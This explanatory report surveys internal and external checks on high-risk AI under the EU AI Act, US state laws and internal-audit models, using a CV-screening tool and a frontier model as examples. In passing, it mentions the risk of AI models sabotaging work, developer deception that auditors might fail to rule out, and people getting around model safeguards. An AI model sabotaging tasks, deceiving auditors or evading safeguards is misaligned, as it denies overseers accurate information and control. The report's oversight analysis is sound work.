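# Independent oversight and internal assurance of high-risk AI systems

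## Who can check a high-risk AI system, and what does each kind of check involve?

A high-risk AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples can include software that helps decide who gets a job interview or a loan, and the most capable general-purpose AI models, which people can use to break into computer systems. Internal assurance means that the developer, or a company that uses the system, has its own staff, including its internal audit team, check that the system is safe and lawful. External oversight means that people outside the company do the checking, whether they are public authorities, private auditors or independent experts. Most working arrangements use both, so people in this field largely disagree about who should do which part and whose decision is final.

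The terms for these checks come from product testing, accounting and computer security. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the words risk losing their meaning.

### Two examples: a CV-screening tool and a frontier model

Suppose a software company sells employers a program that compares each job application with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist. If the program marks women down, it may rank a qualified woman sixtieth, and the recruiter will never open her application. She may not know why she was rejected.

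The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes by which a system can become high-risk under the AI Act, the main European law on AI. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment before sale. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. However, a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

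The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that scores and ranks candidates from their CVs. It is high-risk, even though recruiters can overrule it, because its ranking is a main input to their decision. A tool that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt. The company that develops the system and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the provider, makes this judgement first. A provider that thinks a listed system is not high-risk must write down its reasons, register the system and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. The duties for hiring tools and other listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

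The second example is a frontier model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "frontier" for general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
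- behaviour that nobody intended
- theft of the model or of users' data
- social effects such as emotional dependence on AI

Frontier models don't fit the EU's classification well because it depends on the provider's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The Act therefore covers these models in a separate chapter. A frontier model is high-risk in the ordinary sense, but it is not on the Act's list of high-risk systems. A hiring tool built on it can be.

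### First, second and third parties

Product testers classify checks by the checker's relation to the object being checked. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the standard definitions. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the object. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

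The CV tool's vendor carries out a first-party check when its engineers test their own ranking. An employer carries out a second-party check when it runs last year's applications through the tool before signing a contract. A laboratory with no stake in the sale would carry out a third-party check.

A consultant who does an "internal audit" under the vendor's control is still a first party. ISO/IEC place regulators who protect consumers among the second parties, because they represent users' interests, while most writers on AI policy think of regulators as outsiders. Users' interests may also not include those of everyone the system affects. The employer who uses the CV tool may care mostly about speed and good hires, while the applicants, who bear the harm, are not customers.

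### Who appoints, who pays, who sees, who compels

"Outsider" covers people and organisations in very different positions. A third-party auditor is a private body outside the company that examines evidence and reports a conclusion for others to rely on. A notified body is a private or public testing organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products before sale. A supervisory authority is a public body with legal powers to inspect, order changes and punish. The market surveillance authority is the national supervisory authority that enforces EU product rules, including those on AI, once products are on the market. Outside experts are academics, journalists, campaign groups and research organisations with no official role.

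| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it may see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The company | The company | Potentially everything, if management allows | Nothing by law; it can go to senior management or the board |
| Customer | Itself | Itself | What the seller shows or the contract grants | Only what the contract grants; it can refuse to buy |
| Third-party auditor | Usually the company under audit | Usually the company under audit | What the contract grants | Nothing; it can withhold a favourable conclusion |
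| Notified body | A state authorises it; the provider picks one | The provider, through fees | Technical documents and, where needed, data | It can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate |
| Market surveillance authority | An EU member state | The public | Documents and data; source code under conditions | Corrections, removal from the market, fines |
| Outside expert | Itself, or whoever invites it | Grants, donors, an employer, sometimes the company | Public products and papers, plus what the company shares | Nothing; it can publish |

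The auditor's row needs the most care because much of what an audit involves depends on the contract. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier model developers who give auditors access usually do so through one-off contracts with terms that are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Notified bodies face tighter regulation. The European Commission's *Article 28* requires each EU state to have a notifying authority that assesses, designates and monitors them. Providers are the notified bodies' clients, but the state can revoke a body's licence to work for them.

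The market surveillance authority can inspect a system without the provider hiring or inviting it. Providers must give it full access to documentation and to the data they used to train and test a high-risk system, as far as its task requires; the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording. To get source code under *Article 74* of the Act, the authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the rules. It must also have exhausted the checks it can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. A supervisory authority's mandate is the set of tasks and legal powers it receives.

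Some public bodies have no such powers. The UK AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded government research body, has tested frontier models before release, but its access has depended on the developers' consent, as an auditor's does.

### What each activity produces

Testing is the narrowest activity. ISO/IEC define it as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a set procedure. For the CV tool, a tester might write 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. If the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women, the test result is two rates, 30% and 24%, and a gap of six percentage points. Someone must still decide how large a gap is acceptable before the tool can pass or fail.

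Evaluation is a broader category, which Brundage and colleagues define as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it. An evaluator of the CV tool would investigate where the six points come from, whether applicants with career breaks fare worse too, and how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and would then describe how the tool behaves in use.

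Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If the vendor claims in its brochure that the gap is no more than two points, a verifier repeats the test, finds a gap of six and reports that the claim is false. Verification is limited by what the company chose to claim. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before release. An outsider who confirmed this would learn almost nothing.

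An auditor gathers several kinds of evidence, judges how far the object of the audit meets existing requirements, and reports a conclusion. For the CV tool, the evidence might include the test results, records of the training data, the instructions to recruiters and a file of complaints, and the requirements might be those of the AI Act. The audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, which depends on the auditor's time, access and methods. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

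Certification is a third party's formal statement that the object being assessed meets the requirements. ISO/IEC call such a statement a declaration when the vendor makes it about its own tool, so a certificate and a declaration can contain the same claim but come from different parties. The body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation is a formal statement that the checker, such as a laboratory or certifier, is competent and impartial enough for the work.

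These checks are together called conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a series of steps. Tests, inspections and audits supply evidence, someone decides whether the evidence is good enough, someone issues a statement, and repeat checks keep the statement valid. The assurance this provides depends on which requirements are chosen. In the primer's example, if a standard for coffee pots covers only the electrical safety of the cord, passing it gives no assurance about the heating element. Similarly, a certificate that the CV tool matches candidates to job descriptions accurately would not show whether it treats women fairly. And if the vendor retrains the tool in March, a certificate issued in January may no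 longer describe it accurately.

Writers classify these checks differently. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read the draft AI Act as a plan for Europe-wide auditing under another name, because they use "auditing" for any structured check of conduct or performance against a norm. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, prefers to distinguish generating facts from analysing evidence. A team that measures whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack generates a fact. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it was analysing evidence. Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both, and thinks it odd that proposals such as that of Brundage and colleagues combine them. He seems right that the skills differ, but for the CV tool a small team can both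 run the name test and read the complaints file.

### The parts of independence

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and treat impartiality (objectivity about the outcome) separately. An auditor outside the vendor's control can still lack impartiality because it hopes the vendor will hire it again next year. Splitting independence into parts and asking about each is more useful than treating it as a single property.

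*Money* covers who pays the checker and how much the checker would miss the income. *Appointment* covers who chooses the checker and can replace it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. *Careers* matter because people move between checkers and the companies they check, and Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions. An inspector who hopes to work for a frontier developer has a reason to be lenient. If enough of an overseer's staff and leaders think that way, the overseer can be captured, meaning it serves the interests of those it oversees.

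*Information* is the ability to find things out without relying on what the company selects. *Freedom to publish* is the ability to report findings without the company's approval. Bogen covers much the same ground by asking who decides which systems an inquiry covers, which questions investigators may ask and how much of the answer is made public.

A checker can have some of these parts and lack others. A university researcher who tests a public chatbot has every part except information. An auditor working in a frontier developer's offices may see a great deal but depend on the company for its fee and for permission to publish. The company's internal audit team has the most information but the least of every other part.

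The European Commission's *Article 31* requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars them from selling consultancy that conflicts with their judgement. However, their staff also owe professional secrecy about what they learn, except towards the state authority that supervises them, so the public's access to their judgement is restricted.

Buck distinguishes reports that give the facts behind their conclusion from reports that amount to "based on private facts, things look ok". The second kind may be the only way to use commercially sensitive evidence, but readers have to trust the checker on everything that matters. He adds that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be a nuisance but wouldn't threaten its existence. The same loss would probably threaten an organisation whose whole business is audit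 contracts.

These parts affect audit quality in two ways, because audit quality is the chance that a checker finds a fault multiplied by the chance that it discloses a fault it has found. If an auditor found half of the serious faults and disclosed half of those, the public would hear of a quarter. Poor information mostly makes faults harder to find. Dependence for money, appointment or a future job mostly makes a checker less likely to disclose the faults it finds, though it can also discourage the checker from looking hard.

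### Who does what, and who has the last word

Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to internal safety work and public regulation. The EU's rules for the CV tool combine internal checks with public regulation. The vendor does nearly all the checking. It classifies the tool, tests it and, for this kind of system, can carry out the conformity assessment itself. The employer monitors how the tool performs in use. A market surveillance authority may never examine the tool, but if it does, it can demand the vendor's documents, disagree with the vendor's conclusion and order the tool off the market. The authority's decision prevails unless a court overturns it.

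That arrangement makes the vendor accountable, meaning it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The authority in turn answers to courts and elected politicians. This accountability is one source of legitimacy, which gives people good reason to accept an overseer's decisions. Legitimacy matters to the applicant in sixtieth place, who chose neither the vendor nor the authority.

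The developer of a frontier model can run its own evaluations, invite outside testers to run more and perhaps ask an auditor to review the full documentation. If a tester finds that the model gives real help to someone planning an attack, the tester can warn the developer and, if the contract allows, the public. The developer still decides whether to release the model, unless a public authority has the power to block the release.

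## What does the law let developers check themselves, and where must outsiders come in?

Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor of the CV-screening tool can put it on sale without any outsider having examined it. The Act lists eight areas of sensitive use. Article 43, which sets the assessment procedures, has providers assess their own systems in seven of them: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider sometimes has to go to an outside assessor, called a notified body.

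AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the procedure in that product's law, which may or may not involve an outsider. General-purpose models have separate, partly voluntary rules. In the United States, the states that have acted on frontier AI have mostly required developers to publish what they do without requiring outside checks.

### The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk

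Before any assessment takes place, the provider decides whether the Act's high-risk rules apply at all. The law firm Freshfields describes the exemption for listed systems, in Article 6(3), as a filter that lets providers "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk, if it meets at least one of four conditions. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists the conditions, and each is easy to picture in a recruitment office:

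- The system does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming CVs by language.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter to a candidate.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment. A program that notices when one recruiter has become much stricter than before might qualify.
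- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by translating applications.

The CV tool can't use the exemption because it profiles applicants. Even without the profiling rule, its vendor would struggle to qualify. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not doing preparatory work. To qualify, the vendor would have to remove the ranking it sells.

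Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If these present a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. For example, if a provider's advertisements show a recruiter screening job applicants with the assistant, that use counts as intended even if the terms of service forbid it.

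An employer also becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment, if it sets up an assistant that was not high-risk so that it ranks applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

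Nobody outside the company has to confirm an exemption before the system goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the Act, kept the duty to register an exempted system but shortened the form. It deleted several items, including a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption. The register will still show which condition a provider relied on, but no longer why the provider thinks its system meets that condition. An authority can request the full reasoning, but it now has less information for deciding which providers to ask. This seems a weak point, since a provider that wrongly exempts itself also escapes every later check in this section unless somebody notices.

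### Internal control: the provider assesses itself

The Act calls self-assessment "internal control" and sets out the procedure in Annex VI. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system consists of the provider's written rules for who is responsible for what, how staff test the product and handle data, and what they do when something goes wrong.

The provider then uses the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's main requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark that appears on many European products, registers the system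 and starts selling it.

Annex VI does not require the person doing the assessment to be independent of the team that built the system. A large vendor may use its internal audit team, while a small one may leave the job to the engineer who trained the model. The Act also sets no limit on gaps like the CV tool's six-percentage-point difference between men and women. The vendor must examine its data for bias and deal with what it finds, but it is the first to judge whether the gap is tolerable. Discrimination law still applies to the employer, and an authority may later disagree with the vendor, but neither provides a check before the sale.

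A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. It also covers any change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and documented them. This is sensible for a system that adjusts itself every night, but it also gives providers a reason to describe their planned changes as broadly as they can.

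### When a notified body must assess the system

The biometric systems in question identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions. If a company's software matches faces in security-camera recordings against a database, for example, whether an outsider must check it depends on technical standards.

A harmonised standard is a specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to spell out what a legal requirement means in practice. Common specifications do the same job, but the Commission adopts them itself. If the face-matching company has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the Act's main requirements, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must go to a notified body in any of these cases:

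- Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist.
- The company has applied a harmonised standard only in part, or not at all.
- Common specifications exist and the company has not applied them.
- The Commission published the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses the restricted part.

So even face recognition can reach the market on the vendor's own assessment, once there are standards and the vendor follows them in full.

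Annex VII requires the notified body to examine the provider's quality management system and, separately, the technical documentation for the particular AI system. The body can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for uses on the list. If the system fails, the body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The body also audits the quality management system periodically. Although the body can refuse certification, few systems on the list have to go through this assessment.

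The provider can normally choose any notified body authorised for the type of system. It must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another, which makes it harder to apply to several at once and choose the most lenient. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, the provider has no choice, because the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

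The Omnibus added another exception. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises many AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays that body directly but does not choose it, whereas under the ordinary procedure the provider does both. If the body does the job badly, the Commission can take the work away immediately. This arrangement will cover few systems.

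### The missing standards

Standards also matter in the seven areas where self-assessment is the rule. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Whoever writes the standard therefore decides much of what the provider will check.

Work on the standards has gone slowly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management systems. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published its decision on it in the EU's Official Journal, according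 to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still under development that month.

The first standard does little to free biometrics companies from outside assessment. EVS, which publishes the Estonian edition, links it especially to Article 17, the rule on quality management. The choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the Act's main requirements, such as data quality and accuracy, which are in a different part of the law. If the rules applied today, the face-matching company would apparently have to use a notified body because it would have no relevant standard to follow, though it may have one by the time the rules start. The number of biometric systems that outsiders examine therefore depends partly on how fast committees finish the standards, which has no obvious connection with how dangerous the systems are.

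Outsiders have also found it hard to see how these committees work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. Her request matters for applicants as well as companies, because if a standard contains a weak test for bias, a vendor can follow it faithfully, gain the presumption of conformity and still sell a tool that marks women down.

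### AI inside regulated products

The belief that all high-risk AI needs an outside assessor may come partly from the rules on products. AI in a product is high-risk only where product law requires a third party to assess that product, which could lead people to conclude that an outsider always examines the AI.

Some product laws, however, let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. The Omnibus confirms that a manufacturer can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's main requirements. The option will be of limited use until those exist. A company that makes software for reading X-rays will usually still need a notified body, because medical-device law requires one for most software of that kind.

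Where product law requires a notified body, that body also assesses the AI requirements, including the provider's quality management system, as part of its ordinary work. Bodies already authorised under product law can do this for now if the state has checked that they meet some of the AI Act's conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus taking effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the effective date as 27 July 2026, so they have until January 2028 to apply.

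Some systems fall under both sets of rules. Software that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first is on the Act's list, where developers usually assess their own systems, and may also be a medical device. Under the Omnibus, systems covered by both sets of rules follow the product procedure. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of this part of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

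### Why the EU limited outside assessment

The European Commission's *Recital 125*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains why lawmakers limited third-party assessment outside the product sector, "at least in an initial phase", with biometrics as the exception. They accepted that high-risk systems are complex and that a procedure involving notified bodies is important, but cited the experience that product-safety certifiers have so far and the different nature of the risks.

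The recital's argument rests on a shortage of competent assessors, not on any claim that providers assess themselves well. A body that has spent decades testing lifts or pacemakers has little practice in judging whether a credit-scoring model treats migrants unfairly. A certificate from an assessor who does not understand the problem could be worse than none, because people would rely on it. The Omnibus gives the argument some support, since its preamble lists the slow creation of national conformity assessment arrangements among the reasons for delaying the high-risk rules.

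Notified bodies build skill by certifying systems. If no provider of hiring or credit tools ever has to use one, few will learn to assess those tools, and the reason for leaving them out will still hold in ten years. Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other seven areas without the full legislative process, although Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge internal control, it will need evidence about systems that no outsider had to examine before sale.

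### The new dates, and the systems they leave out

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the relevant date, the Act does not require providers to carry out either kind of conformity assessment.

Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. The rules apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus specifies that having a single unit on the market before that date is enough. If the vendor lawfully sells its first copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after December without even a self-assessment, as long as the design stays the same. Software changes often, so many vendors may lose this exemption fairly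 soon, but that depends on what authorities and courts count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

### General-purpose models: external evaluators under the Code of Practice

Article 43 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. The Act requires developers of the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, but not to bring in an outside evaluator. The commitment to use outside evaluators appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose whether to sign. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025.

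The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission presents the Code as a practical compliance tool comparable to such standards, but that only standards carry the presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

In the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must know the field in question, for example biological weapons or cyberattacks, and have experience in testing models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The Code makes two exceptions:

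- The developer may go without external evaluators for a given risk if the new model is at least about as safe, in that respect, as an earlier model that qualifies as a safe point of comparison.
- It may also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

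Both exceptions depend on the developer's judgement. The developer compares its new model with the old one and decides whether the people who answered its call are qualified enough. It must justify these decisions in the model report it sends to the AI Office, so an implausible excuse could cause it trouble later. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could easily abuse it by offering terms that no serious evaluator could accept. Evaluators who do take part cannot veto a release. The developer considers their results alongside its own and makes the decision.

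The Code also regulates checking inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out how to interpret this part. A signatory must define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assurance is the closest of these roles to internal audit because it involves checking whether the others are doing their jobs. The study concentrates on how to divide these responsibilities because it finds that this part of the Code most needs clarifying.

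### California: disclosure first, auditors perhaps later

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including its approach to using third parties for this work. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

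A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply with SB 53 by disclosing that fact. But the law makes some voluntary promises binding. If a developer writes in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. This gives developers an incentive to promise less outside checking. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026.

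Two further California bills deal with the checkers themselves. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies, now known as independent verification organisations, and developers could choose to seek their certification. The bill's early text gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries their models had caused. The worry is that an injured person could lose a case because a private body that the developer had picked from the state's list had approved the model.

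Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, also from 2025, is narrower. It would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and accept reports of misconduct, but it would not require any company to have an audit. A register can help clients find auditors and learn which ones have drawn complaints, but enrolment is much weaker evidence of competence than the assessment an EU state makes before it authorises a notified body.

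### Other American audit rules

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, sets the clearest American requirement for an outside check on a hiring tool. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary. The auditor cannot be anyone who helped build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

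So the CV tool needs an outside audit in New York but not in the EU. But the New York audit is far narrower, covering selection rates and not data quality, security or human oversight. It has no pass mark, so the CV tool can stay in use under this law with its six-point gap as long as the employer publishes the figures.

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies on frontier developers' own safety protocols and on incident reports to the state. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives a company a defence against enforcement if it found the violation through its own testing or through an internal review that follows a recognised risk framework. This encourages companies to look for faults but gives them no reason to let outsiders check their systems.

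### Who would evaluate under a federal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the US Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for the most advanced AI systems. Developers could not release such a system without taking part.

### Who checks under each regime

| Regime | Who checks | When | Who chooses the checker | Does the result bind? |
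|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: seven listed areas, including hiring and credit | The provider | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | The provider | The provider may sell on its own declaration; an authority can overrule it |
| EU AI Act: biometrics, with standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body | As above | The provider | As above for self-assessment; a notified body can refuse a certificate |
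| EU AI Act: biometrics, with standards missing or partly applied | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority for police, migration and EU bodies | Before sale, with periodic audits afterwards | Usually the provider; the law assigns the public authority | Yes; the provider cannot sell without a certificate |
| EU AI Act: systems under the AI Office that need outside assessment | A notified body acting for the Commission | Before sale | The Commission | Yes |
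| EU AI Act: regulated products | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on product law | Before sale | Usually the manufacturer | Yes, where product law requires a notified body |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer and external evaluators, with two exceptions | Before release | The developer | No; the developer decides on release |
| California SB 53 | The developer; outsiders are optional | Publication at or before release | The developer | No, but the developer must follow its published framework |
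| California SB 813 (as proposed) | An independent verification organisation | When a developer seeks certification | The developer, from bodies the state designates | No; taking part is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 (as proposed) | An auditor enrolled with the state | When another rule or a client calls for an audit | The bill leaves this open | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Within the year before use | The employer or vendor | An audit is compulsory, but there is no pass mark |
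| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | The Department of Energy | Before release | The law | A developer that does not take part cannot release |

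## Why not leave the checking to the developer?

Current rules leave most of the checking to the company that built the system. That would be reasonable if companies checked well and acted on what they found. Some companies in other industries have elaborate arrangements for doing both, and researchers have worked out how AI developers could copy them.

### The three lines model

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reports that the model's origins are unclear, but that it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank regulators started recommending it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors from 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

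Schuett suggests that the first line at an AI company would be the staff who build the product, from the leaders of research projects up to the executive in charge of research. They would have to identify and reduce the risks of their own work. The second line would be the risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line would be internal audit, which assesses the other two and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it audits.

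Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a new model. The research lead tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks. The risk team, which wrote the policy requiring this test, questions the result. The internal auditor asks whether the test could have revealed the ability and whether anyone cut the test short to meet the launch date, then reports the findings to the board.

The board needs internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI, where directors reportedly felt that chief executive Sam Altman had withheld information. They fired him and then had to resign. Schuett doesn't claim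 that an internal audit team would have changed the outcome.

There is little evidence that the three lines of defense model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. For example, in a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, though this is a measure of perceived risk, not actual risk. Critics also complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", that the first line is rewarded for taking risks, and that the second line is too close to the first.

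AI companies have also been slow to adopt internal audit. In his later article, Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit team of this kind, although he noted that companies might have one without announcing it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that developers were paying for outside tests of particular abilities and for security certificates, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking how each company as a whole controlled risk.

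Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things that an internal audit team could examine. The first is the model itself, for example whether its filters block dangerous answers. The second is the systems around the model, such as controls against theft. The third is governance, including who can halt a release and who can overrule them. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. They also don't protect against theft. Governance changes more slowly, so findings about it stay current for longer.

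### How an internal audit of one system works

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for auditing a single AI system before launch. They illustrate it with two invented products. One is a tool that screens families for possible child abuse, and the other is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The audit has five stages:

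1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which ethical principles the company has promised to follow. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the system's effects on society.
2. Mapping: they record who built each part, interview those people and start listing the ways the system could fail. With the screening tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.
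3. Collecting documents: they check that the engineers have recorded how they built the model and what data they used, and they can make the team write any missing records. The photo booth's records show that 78% of the faces in its data belonged to people aged 45 or under.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they consider most serious, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
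5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a report. The photo booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger switched off by default. The company might delay or cancel the screening tool.

The main advantage of internal checking is timing. An internal auditor of the CV-screening tool could trace its six-point gap between men and women to the underlying data and have the engineers fix it before the tool rejected anyone. An outsider who tests the tool after launch can only limit the damage.

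However, the auditors measure the system against the company's own principles. If these are vague or undemanding, a thorough audit will show only that the system meets a low standard. Raji and colleagues also do not specify how small a gap between groups should be before a company accepts it. They acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests, and warn that audits could become a way to manage the company's reputation.

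### The case for outsiders

A developer that checks its own system has a financial stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier developers compete on capability and speed while deciding whether their systems are too risky to release. This pressures safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a system early. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would cost so much that, as Schuett observes, the people involved have strong incentives to judge the safeguards adequate.

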